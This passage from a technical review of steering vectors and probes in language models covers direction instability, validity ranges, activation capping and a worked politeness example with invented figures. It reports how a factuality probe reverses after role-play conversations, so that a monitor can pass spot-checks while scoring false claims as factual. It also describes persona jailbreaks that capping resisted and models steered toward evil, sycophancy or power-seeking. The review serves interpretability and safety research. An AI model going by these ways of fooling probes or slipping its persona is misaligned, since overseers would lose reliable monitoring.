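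If the vectors all worked through one shared direction, they should help and hurt roughly the same inputs. Braun found that their effects on individual inputs agreed much less than their average effects on whole datasets did. The vector from five worked examples even correlated negatively with many of the others. So the vectors probably don't all work through one shared direction. Their averages may agree simply because some datasets are easier to shift than others, whatever the vector. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in Llama and Qwen, with a correlation of 0.77.

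In Braun's interpretation, each prompt type gives a different linear approximation to a behaviour that the model represents nonlinearly. His experiments are compatible with this, but they did not measure nonlinearity directly. They show that a difference-of-means vector depends heavily on the prompts used to build it, so calling it "the direction" for a behaviour is an overstatement.

Other work has also found that vectors with different directions can have similar effects. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors that make a model treat a code name such as "City 12345" as a real place such as London. These vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious alternative, the activation for "London" minus the activation for the code name, but that alternative also worked well at early layers. Retraining with a different random seed gave yet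 another direction.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) concerns whether a model's written reasoning reflects what led to its answer. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them did not change the model's behaviour.

### A factuality direction and "opposite day"

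A long conversation can also change what a direction detects, without any intervention on the activations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They used logistic regression to find a direction that separated factual from nonfactual answers. This design shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given.

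They summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the nonfactual answer)

The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when the order has reversed. The probe's constant b cancels in the subtraction. If a factual answer scores 3 and a nonfactual one −3, the margin is 6. If both scores fall by 4, the probe classifies both answers as nonfactual, but the margin is still 6. A negative margin is therefore a more serious problem than a shifted threshold.

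The first test used a short prompt in which the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for opposite answers. The prompt then shows the model answering two questions wrongly. The opposite-day exchange greatly reduced the margin on new factual questions, and adding the two wrong answers made it negative. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and Qwen3 14B gave similar but noisier results.

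This suggests that the direction had been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. In ordinary use that is nearly always the factual answer, so the original examples could not distinguish the two. Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction with opposite-day versions of the questions included, labelled according to the real facts, and used the refitted direction for their main tests. This is the same remedy as training a truth probe on both affirmative and negated statements.

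### What happened over longer conversations

The team replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, which had been published, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. At several points, the team asked generic questions and questions about the conversation's topic.

For the generic questions, the factuality margin stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic, it became negative in both conversations, so the direction gave higher scores to the answers that the researchers had labelled nonfactual. The model's own answers changed too:

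| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case, because people dispute whether a denial is the factual answer to a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The team chose this more extreme conversation partly to avoid such ambiguity.

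Refitting the direction on opposite-day examples made little difference in these conversations, because the refitted direction reversed much as the original did. The conversations evidently changed some correlate of factuality that the opposite-day examples did not.

A similar reversal occurred when the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying another model's words, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible. The reversal also appeared at most layers where the probe could detect factuality, beginning about a third of the way through the network.

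Stories changed the margin far less than the conversations did. The margin hardly changed after the model appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It shifted more after a story about a language model that shared Gemma's name and became conscious.

The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Larger models may adapt their representations more to the context, or the smallest model may not follow long conversations well enough to be affected. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't separate these possibilities.

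They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a truth direction without labels by requiring consistent scores for opposite answers. It often reversed on questions about the topic, and after a conversation it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

The supervised direction's stability on general facts is useful to someone monitoring a model, but it can also mislead them. They might check that the probe still works by inserting a few questions with known answers. In the chakras conversation, the probe would pass this check while scoring false claims about chakras as factual.

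### Opposite effects from the same push

Lampinen and colleagues then tested whether steering depends on the conversation. They fitted another direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". Pushing along this direction made the model more likely to say "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to say "No" after the chakras conversation.

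The conversation had evidently moved the activation to a region where the slope of the response along this direction had the opposite sign. But in the consciousness conversation, the push had similar effects at the start and end, so a steering vector that still works after one long conversation may fail after another.

This experiment doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction from the earlier tests. That direction came from activations at the answer, once the model had received "Yes" or "No", whereas the team steered with a different vector at an earlier token. They acknowledge that they haven't established a causal role for the factuality direction or explained how the conversations change it.

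### Whether the meaning changed or the model took on a role

One possible explanation is that the direction changed meaning for certain topics, so that a high score on those topics no longer indicated a factual answer. A change across all topics should have affected general facts too, but they kept their scores in the same conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues favour a second explanation, in which the model plays a role and the direction tracks what is true from that role's point of view. This would explain why general facts were stable, since a character who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. It would also explain why stories had little effect, because the model can write about a character without speaking as one.

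The best support for the role explanation comes from a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The factuality scores swung back and forth as Gemma processed each side in turn. *Representations in Motion* (2026) groups the conversation study with work on representations that reorganise as context accumulates, but accumulation alone would not explain this repeated switching. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) is closer to the role explanation because it treats a persona as a context that rearranges the relations among a model's other representations.

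At the end of the chakras conversation, the team added an exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin on chakra questions moved a long way back towards its original value but stayed negative. The margin on general-fact questions fell, although the model still answered about 95% of them correctly. A change of role can therefore partly reverse the effect of the earlier conversation.

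The third explanation is that the direction always represented something other than factuality, perhaps something like "the answer that fits this speaker", which matches the factual answer in ordinary questions. This is compatible with the role explanation and may describe the same mechanism. The practical difference is whether the model still represents the real facts elsewhere while it plays the role.

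To help answer this, researchers could fit a new direction on topic questions from both inside and outside conversations, with labels based on the real facts. If that direction worked in conversations it had not been fitted on, the facts would still be available and the original probe would have picked up the wrong feature. Lampinen and colleagues did not report such a test. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found general truth directions by training across several domains, which makes this outcome plausible but doesn't show whether it holds for long role-plays.

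The evidence also comes from only a few conversations, most of them chosen because they lead a model to make unusual claims, so it doesn't show how often a factuality direction reverses in ordinary use. Asking a test question may change the role the model is playing, so the measurements may not exactly reflect its state before the question.

### When the model itself changes

Further training changes the function that produces the activations, so the same prompt can give a different h. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, studied how linear structure changes during training, mostly in a network's weights. They trained a transformer with about 500,000 parameters on four tasks with sequences of digits. They then trained it on one task until it forgot others, and retrained it briefly on all four.

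For a given task, the gradients that would improve performance lay mostly within a small subspace of the possible weight changes. Over 100 steps of retraining, this subspace rotated, and its overlap with the original fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17. When the weights could move only within the original subspace, the model answered 10% of test items correctly, compared with 30% after unrestricted training.

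This drift does not show that concept directions in activation space drift at the same rate. The gradient depends on what the model still has to learn, while a concept direction is a difference between activations the model already produces. A gradient can turn just because training fixes some errors faster than others. Suppose it starts as (1, 1) and each step halves the first entry and reduces the second by 5%. After ten steps it is about (0.001, 0.6), a turn of almost 45 degrees, even though the shape of the loss has not changed.

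Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also tested a direct link between the two spaces. They took one gradient step on true-or-false statements in Qwen2.5-0.5B and measured how the average activation moved. At the best layers, this shift had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with a difference-of-means vector for truth. Adding the shift to the original model's activations improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. The alignment disappeared when the learning rate was ten times as high. These results come from one small model and one task.

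*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a related effect over longer training. Researchers steered one model and fine-tuned a second model on the steered model's outputs. The second model's activations shifted towards the steering vector, with a similarity above 0.5 when training updated small added matrices and above 0.3 when it updated all the weights. Random vectors also had this effect, so the vector doesn't need to represent a meaningful concept.

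If fine-tuning moves every activation along a probe's direction, the probe will flag too many examples at its old threshold, even if the direction is still correct.

Steering vectors trained on one version of a model have partly worked on other versions. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, then swapped them between base models and their fine-tuned relatives. Vectors from instruction-tuned or maths-tuned versions improved base models by 28 to 74% as much as the base models' own vectors did. The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions. A figure as low as 28% is weak evidence for "largely", and Braun's results show that vectors can have similar average effects while pointing in different directions.

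A direction can also remain in a model's weights after it stops influencing behaviour. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) builds a steering direction into a model's weights, then fine-tunes the whole model. Its subtitle summarises the result as "Behavioural Recovery Without Weight-Edit Reversal". An edit that is still intact after further training therefore may not still steer the model.

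## How to test the range over which a direction holds

Prompts, conversations and further training can change what a direction does, so any claim about a direction should come with a validity range, meaning the activation shifts and populations over which tests have confirmed the claim. Researchers can estimate part of this range from the network's derivatives or by comparing shifted activations with ordinary ones. They can also measure it directly by steering at many strengths and on many kinds of input.

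### A radius from three derivatives

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, gives a formula for how far one can push before the effect stops being proportional to the push. It starts from the model's loss on a given text. If L(α) is the loss after adding αv, a Taylor expansion approximates the change near α = 0 by a polynomial:

L(α) − L(0) ≈ gα + cα²/2 + tα³/6

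Here g is the slope of the loss along the direction, c is its curvature (how fast the slope changes) and t is the third derivative (how fast the curvature changes). The linear account of steering keeps only gα. One then picks a tolerance τ and finds the α at which the other two terms, both counted as positive, add up to a fraction τ of the linear term:

|c|α²/2 + |t|α³/6 = τ|g|α

Dividing by α gives a quadratic equation:

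|t|α²/6 + |c|α/2 = τ|g|

Its positive solution is the Taylor radius:

radius = (3/|t|) × (√(c²/4 + 2τ|t||g|/3) − |c|/2)

For g = 1, c = 4, t = 6 and τ = 0.5, the equation is α² + 2α = 0.5 and the radius is about 0.22. At that strength the linear term is 0.22 and the corrections total 0.11. At α = 1 the linear term is 1 and the corrections total 3, so the push changes the loss four times as much as the slope predicts.

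The formula is conservative because it adds the sizes of the two corrections. The cubic term changes sign with α and the quadratic term does not, so the corrections add for pushes in one direction and partly cancel for pushes in the other. If t were −6 in the example, the corrections would stay below half of the linear term until α = 0.29 for positive pushes and α = −0.22 for negative pushes.

Doubling the length of v halves the radius, so a radius means little without the vector's length. The radius is also tiny when the slope is close to zero, whatever the other derivatives are. In the example, it falls to 0.0025 when g = 0.01, a slope that might occur on an activation plateau.

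The loss also doesn't measure the concept. Shifting activations along a politeness direction could change the log-odds of a polite reply in exact proportion to α while the loss curved sharply. The derivation works for any smooth measure of the output, so someone interested in politeness can use those log-odds instead.

### How well the radius predicts the end of linearity

The post compares the formula's radius with a measured one, the largest push at which the effect was still close to linear. The tests covered eight small models, with 120 inputs each and seven ways of finding directions. Six were transformers from the Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, and the other two were Mamba models. Among examples where a radius could be resolved, the correlation between the predicted and measured radii ranged from 0.49 to 0.80.

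These correlations show that the formula ranks directions and inputs fairly well, but not that it predicts the radius accurately. If the vectors differed in length, that alone would produce some correlation, because a longer vector has both a smaller predicted radius and a smaller measured radius. The evidence for using all three derivatives comes only from Gemma, where they predicted the measured radius better than the slope alone. Pythia and Mamba had too few samples to show the same gain.

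At α = 1, linearity failed on a median of 92% of inputs across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, with a range of 52% to 100%. Because α = 1 is a common default setting, these figures are a warning, although they depend on the lengths of the vectors.

The post has one author and appears to have no paper version or independent replication. The closest independent evidence concerns attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of an activation with its value from another prompt. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, judge these estimates by the ratio of the quadratic term to the linear one. For a push αv, this ratio is |c|α/(2|g|), so their score gives the Taylor radius without the cubic term. In the numerical example, the ratio reaches 0.5 at α = 0.25, close to the full radius of 0.22.

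Zhang and Wang also estimated how fast the curvature changes along each replacement and used this to bound the remaining error. The bound held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It probably failed in the others because they measured the curvature at only three points, which can miss the place where it changes fastest. They found that the curvature calculation has to include all the later layers, because curvature at the altered component alone was 2 to 66 times smaller than the total and barely correlated with it.

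Calculated derivatives can also be wrong. The LessWrong post leaves out a ninth model, RWKV-7, because its curvature and third derivative were about 1,000 times larger than expected, probably because of how the software implements that architecture. A few small pushes in both directions would reveal an error this large.

The gradient can underestimate or overestimate an intervention's effect. According to the post, attribution patching at α = 1 captured only 23 to 47% of the true effect, as expected if the push moved the activation off a plateau. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), which tested a small trained model, gradients predicted the effect of moderate interventions well but overestimated the effect of larger ones, because the response had begun to level off. Measuring a few real interventions and using them to rescale all the gradient estimates by one factor corrected much of the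 error.

Two nearly identical vectors can have quite different radii. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removes the small part of a steering vector that lies along the directions of sharpest curvature. The cleaned vector typically had a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original, but the upper limit on its curvature was lower by a median factor of 4. In the numerical example, reducing c from 4 to 1 with g and t unchanged raises the radius from 0.22 to 0.5.

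### Useful pushes beyond the radius

The post also tests the radius as a rule for choosing the steering strength on the SAEBench-Unlearning benchmark. The task is to make a model forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its general ability above a set floor. The standard method succeeds by pushing along ten directions with one fixed strength. That strength was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance tested and 53.7 times the radius at the tightest. When the author replaced the fixed strength with the radius, the model forgot less, and its general ability fell below the floor at every tolerance.

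So a push outside the linear range can be what a task needs. The linear range covers only proportionality, the first of the four claims about a stronger push. The loss of general ability also shows that a push chosen by the radius can be harmful, because the radius compares parts of one effect with each other and doesn't measure side effects.

In another test, the author steered a chat model towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that strengths based on the radius beat the strongest fixed strength on both effect and coherence for 37 of 45 prompts. With a smaller Mistral model as judge, the number fell to 21. The comparison mainly shows that the strongest fixed strength was too high, not that the radius is better than a well-chosen fixed strength.

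The alternative is to measure the linear range by steering the model. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) steers at a range of strengths, finds the interval where a trait's score follows a straight line, and checks it on held-out data. For a power-seeking vector, the score flattened at strengths below about −0.6 and peaked at about 0.5, so the interval was −0.6 to 0.5. This takes more work than computing three derivatives, but it covers shifts of the size people use in practice. Even when the average score follows a straight line, the vector can have the opposite effect on some inputs, as Tan and colleagues found.

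### Comparing a push with ordinary activations

The typical-range test needs no derivatives or labels. One runs the model on ordinary inputs, records each activation's projection onto the unit vector u = v/|v|, and notes percentiles such as the 1st and 99th. Adding αv to an activation h changes its projection from u · h to u · h + α|v|. If the new value is above the 99th percentile, the push has moved the activation further along the direction than almost any ordinary input would. The percentiles should come from the same layer and token position as the activations to be steered. Estimating extreme percentiles takes a lot of data, since only five of 500 inputs lie above the 99th.

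This test checks each coordinate separately, so a pushed activation can pass it and still be very unusual. Suppose two coordinates of an activation each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.95, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Steering moves an activation from (−1, −1) to (1, −1). Both coordinates are still only one standard deviation from the mean, but the difference between them goes from 0 to 2, which is 6.3 standard deviations from its own mean.

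The Mahalanobis distance detects such combinations by taking the covariance into account:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. The distance for (1, −1) is 6.3. But estimating Σ for 4,096 dimensions takes many thousands of activations, and even an accurate estimate does not capture curved shapes. For example, activations for the days of the week form a ring whose centre is at distance zero from the mean, although no day produces an activation there.

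Plain distance is easier to calculate but can be a poor guide in many dimensions. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) sets the length of each push to the distance between the activation and the nearer of two class means, one for requests the model accepts and one for those it refuses. The paper treats the region within that distance as covered by the training data. Suppose each of 4,000 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the two class means are 5 apart. A typical activation is then about 63 from its own class mean, so the rule would allow a push more than 12 times as long as the gap between the classes.

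### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a typical range to limit how far a chat model can drift from its usual character. They recorded activations while models answered questions as themselves and while they played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a demon. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation for the model's default behaviour minus the mean for the roles it fully adopted. In simulated conversations, projections onto this axis stayed within the typical range when the user wanted help with coding, but fell well below it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical conversations about AI.

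Their intervention, activation capping, sets a floor q on the projection:

h ← h − u × min(u · h − q, 0)

Suppose the floor q is 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If the projection is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3u and raises the projection to 10. Capping moves only the activations whose projections are below the floor, and only as far as the floor, while ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount.

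Lu and colleagues chose the floor from the projections of 912,000 responses, trying the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping a single layer was not enough, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the method on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character willing to give harmful help. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

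These results are promising, but the team chose the layers and the percentile using the same evaluations that produced them, and Raj found that evidence of harmlessness often doesn't replicate on new questions. The team did test the chosen settings on several long conversations in which the uncapped model had encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, and the capped model responded much more safely.

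According to the paper, the floor also lies close to the default Assistant's average projection, not at the edge of normal behaviour. If default responses are spread evenly around that average, the cap slightly raises the projections of about half of them. A normal projection does not guarantee a harmless character. The model was at similar distances from the Assistant when playing an angel and a demon, but it gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

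A typical range can also depend on the population. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the procedure for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. English was the only one whose average default activation lay above the English floor. In the other 30, an English cap would raise the activation during the model's ordinary behaviour, as if the model had drifted. The researchers didn't run the capped model in those languages, so we don't know whether this would do any harm.

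The axis also differed between languages. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. These values fall short of 1 partly because of noise, which can be estimated by fitting each axis twice on separate samples. The two English axes had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and the two Swahili axes had a cosine of 0.886. If the languages shared a single true axis and the noise was independent, we would expect a cosine of about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93 between an English axis and a Swahili one, far above the measured 0.38.

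The choice of axis affected steering much less than we would expect from the angles between the axes. Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant after a jailbreak prompt in nine languages. The model gave harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often with the language's own axis than with the English axis.

### A score for choosing the layer

Before measuring a vector's range, it helps to know whether steering can work at a given layer at all. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes an accessibility score for concepts with one-word answers, such as a country's continent. The method applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a layer's activation, as if the network ended there. The score is the share of prompts for which the most probable word is then the correct answer. Computing it requires no training.

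Billa tested whether the score predicts how much a difference-of-means vector raises the probability of a target answer. Across 24 families of two-answer concepts in five models, the rank correlation between a concept's highest score at any layer and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. In a separate test across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, the correlations within five broader types of task were 0.72 to 0.87. This correlation across layers arises partly because both the score and the effect tend to rise with depth. Controlling for depth reduced the pooled correlation to about 0.51.

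The correlation across concepts arises partly because concepts with a score near zero also have effects near zero. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but at least 0.84 in Llama-8B and two Qwen models. The score may therefore be better at identifying concepts for which steering will fail than at ranking the rest. The paper recommends against difference-of-means steering if the score is below 0.05 at every layer, and otherwise recommends steering at the layer with the highest score. In Gemma, that layer matched or nearly matched the best layer for four of the five broader tasks. For geography, steering at that layer produced almost none of the effect available at the best layer.

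A trained probe would have been a much worse guide to where steering works. In the same experiments, a logistic regression probe classified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

A concept can score well even when steering has little room to raise the target word's probability. For gender, the score was 0.50, but "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, and steering raised it by only 0.012. The score also has no obvious equivalent for behaviours such as politeness, which don't correspond to one word. At Gemma's middle layer, the score was zero for all five tasks, while refusal steering worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model. A low score is therefore a reason to expect steering to fail for one-word answers, but not for behaviour in general.

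### A procedure, worked on an invented direction

Suppose a company wants its customer-service model to write more politely. Its researchers compute a difference-of-means vector v from one layer's activations on polite and blunt English emails. The numbers below are invented. The vector has length 5 and the average activation has length 50, so adding αv with α = 1 moves an activation by a tenth of its usual length. Projections onto v average 0 for blunt emails and 5 for polite ones, and 98% of ordinary emails have projections between −4 and 9.

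The researchers set limits before they look at any results. They will call the effect proportional while it stays within 20% of what the initial slope predicts. At least 90% of replies must be coherent, and accuracy on unrelated questions may fall by at most two percentage points. Whether the model agrees to the customer's request should not change, since it can refuse politely, so they allow the log-odds of agreement to change by at most 0.5.

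They then steer the replies to 200 neutral emails at several strengths in both directions. To measure politeness, they record the change in the log-odds of a polite reply over a blunt one with the same content. As a control, they repeat this with 100 random vectors of length 5, built from differences between randomly paired activations, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do.

| α | Politeness log-odds | 95% of random vectors | Agreement log-odds | Coherent replies | Accuracy on other questions |
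|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.9 | within ±0.6 | −1.3 | 71% | 57% |
| −1 | −1.5 | within ±0.3 | −0.4 | 94% | 63% |
| −0.5 | −0.9 | within ±0.1 | −0.2 | 97% | 64% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 64% |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | within ±0.1 | +0.1 | 98% | 64% |
| 1 | +2.0 | within ±0.3 | +0.3 | 96% | 63% |
| 2 | +3.0 | within ±0.6 | +1.4 | 92% | 62% |
| 4 | +3.4 | within ±1.5 | +2.5 | 35% | 44% |

In the politeness column, the slope near zero is about 1.95, so a proportional effect would be −1.95 at α = −1 and +3.9 at α = 2. The measured effects are 23% smaller at both strengths, so among the strengths tested, the effect is proportional only from −0.5 to 1. Politeness still keeps rising from α = −2 to α = 4. At every strength, it changes much more than it does with most random vectors, so the effect isn't just a result of the size of the shift.

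The Taylor radius gives a similar result here. If g is 1.95, c is 0.4 and t is −1.2, the radius at a tolerance of 0.2 is 0.98. Calculating it first would help the researchers choose which strengths to test. If the radius had been 0.1, every strength in the table would have been too large to show the linear range.

Coherence and accuracy test the third claim, that the output stays intact. Both stay within their limits from α = −1 to α = 2. Recording them for some of the random vectors too would help show what causes the damage at α = 4. If random pushes at that strength also made most replies incoherent, the damage would come mainly from the size of the push, and a better politeness vector of the same length might not avoid it.

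The agreement column tests the fourth claim, that the direction still represents the same concept. At α = 2 the replies are more polite and still coherent, but the model has also become much more willing to grant requests. A company that measured only politeness and coherence would choose this setting and might pay out refunds it didn't owe. This setting also moves the average projection out of the typical range. Neutral emails have an average projection of 2.5, which α = 1 raises to 7.5 and α = 2 raises to 12.5, well above the limit of 9. With a standard deviation of 2, about a fifth of the activations already lie above 9 at α = 1, so the average alone understates how unusual that shift is.

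The next step is to test, without steering, whether the direction still separates polite messages from blunt ones in populations that weren't used to fit it. The researchers collect labelled messages from each population, score the old direction on them, and refit it on the new data, as in the earlier transfer tests. To find out how much of any change in angle is noise, they refit twice on separate samples and apply the square-root formula from the language example.

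| Population | AUROC, old direction | Accuracy at old threshold | AUROC, refitted | Cosine, old and refitted | Cosine expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New English emails | 0.96 | 89% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Chat messages | 0.93 | 70% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Legal letters | 0.71 | 62% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| German emails | 0.78 | 64% | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

In chat messages, the old direction ranks examples almost as well as a new one, so the main problem is the threshold, which a small labelled sample could correct. In legal letters, politeness is hard to read with any linear probe, so refitting doesn't help, and the low cosine between the old and new directions is about what noise would produce. In German emails, politeness is easy to read, but the best direction for reading it has changed. These results bear on the fourth claim only as it applies to readout.

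To test whether the vector controls politeness, the researchers repeat the steering test in each population and in any context where the company expects to use the vector, such as after a system prompt or a long conversation. They steer at strengths of +0.5 and −0.5 and count the inputs on which politeness rises with the positive push and falls with the negative one. They check both pushes because opposite pushes can raise the same score, as Raj found for hallucination. They also record the difference in log-odds between the two pushes, which equals the average slope because the strengths are 1 apart.

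| Context, with 200 inputs each | Average slope | Inputs moved the right way by both pushes | Inputs moved the wrong way by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English emails | +1.9 | 94% | 2% |
| Chat messages | +1.6 | 90% | 3% |
| Legal letters | +0.1 | 41% | 37% |
| German emails | +1.4 | 86% | 5% |
| English emails, after the model has played a rude character | −0.8 | 21% | 67% |

The vector still steers German emails well, although it is a poor probe for them. It has no reliable effect on legal letters, where it moves about as many inputs the wrong way as the right way. After the rude role-play, its effect reverses on most inputs, much as it did for questions about chakras after the chakras conversation. A reversal is more dangerous than no effect, because the company would make the model ruder while trying to make it polite. The test should also include the strength the company means to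 use, because an effect that has the right sign for a small push can reverse for a large one.

These measurements give each of the four claims its own range, and a report on the vector should state them separately.

| Claim | How to test it | Result for English emails | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect is proportional to the push | Compare the sweep with a straight line | −0.5 to 1 | Slope, tolerance, and the spread of slopes between inputs |
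| The effect keeps growing | Check that the concept rises at every step | −2 to 4 | The whole curve, with random vectors of equal length |
| The output stays coherent | Rate the replies and test unrelated abilities | −1 to 2 | Limits set in advance, and the judge used |
| The direction still denotes the same concept | Measure separable concepts, then repeat the readout and steering tests in each population and context | −1 to 1, except after the rude role-play | Old and refitted AUROC, the angle and its noise, and the inputs moved each way |

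Such a report should also give the layer, the token positions and the length of v, along with the change in the activation's angle and length, as Aparin and Gaintseva recommend. For a typical neutral email in the example, α = 1 raises the activation's cosine with v from 0.05 to 0.15 and makes the activation 1% longer. At α = 4, the cosine is 0.41 and the activation is 10% longer.

The researchers can choose a strength with the two-step search described earlier, staying within the range that holds for the claims they need. If they need polite replies that don't give in to customers, α can be at most 1. This limit comes from English emails, so they would need to repeat the full sweep before using it for chat messages or German emails. They should also check the chosen setting on new emails.
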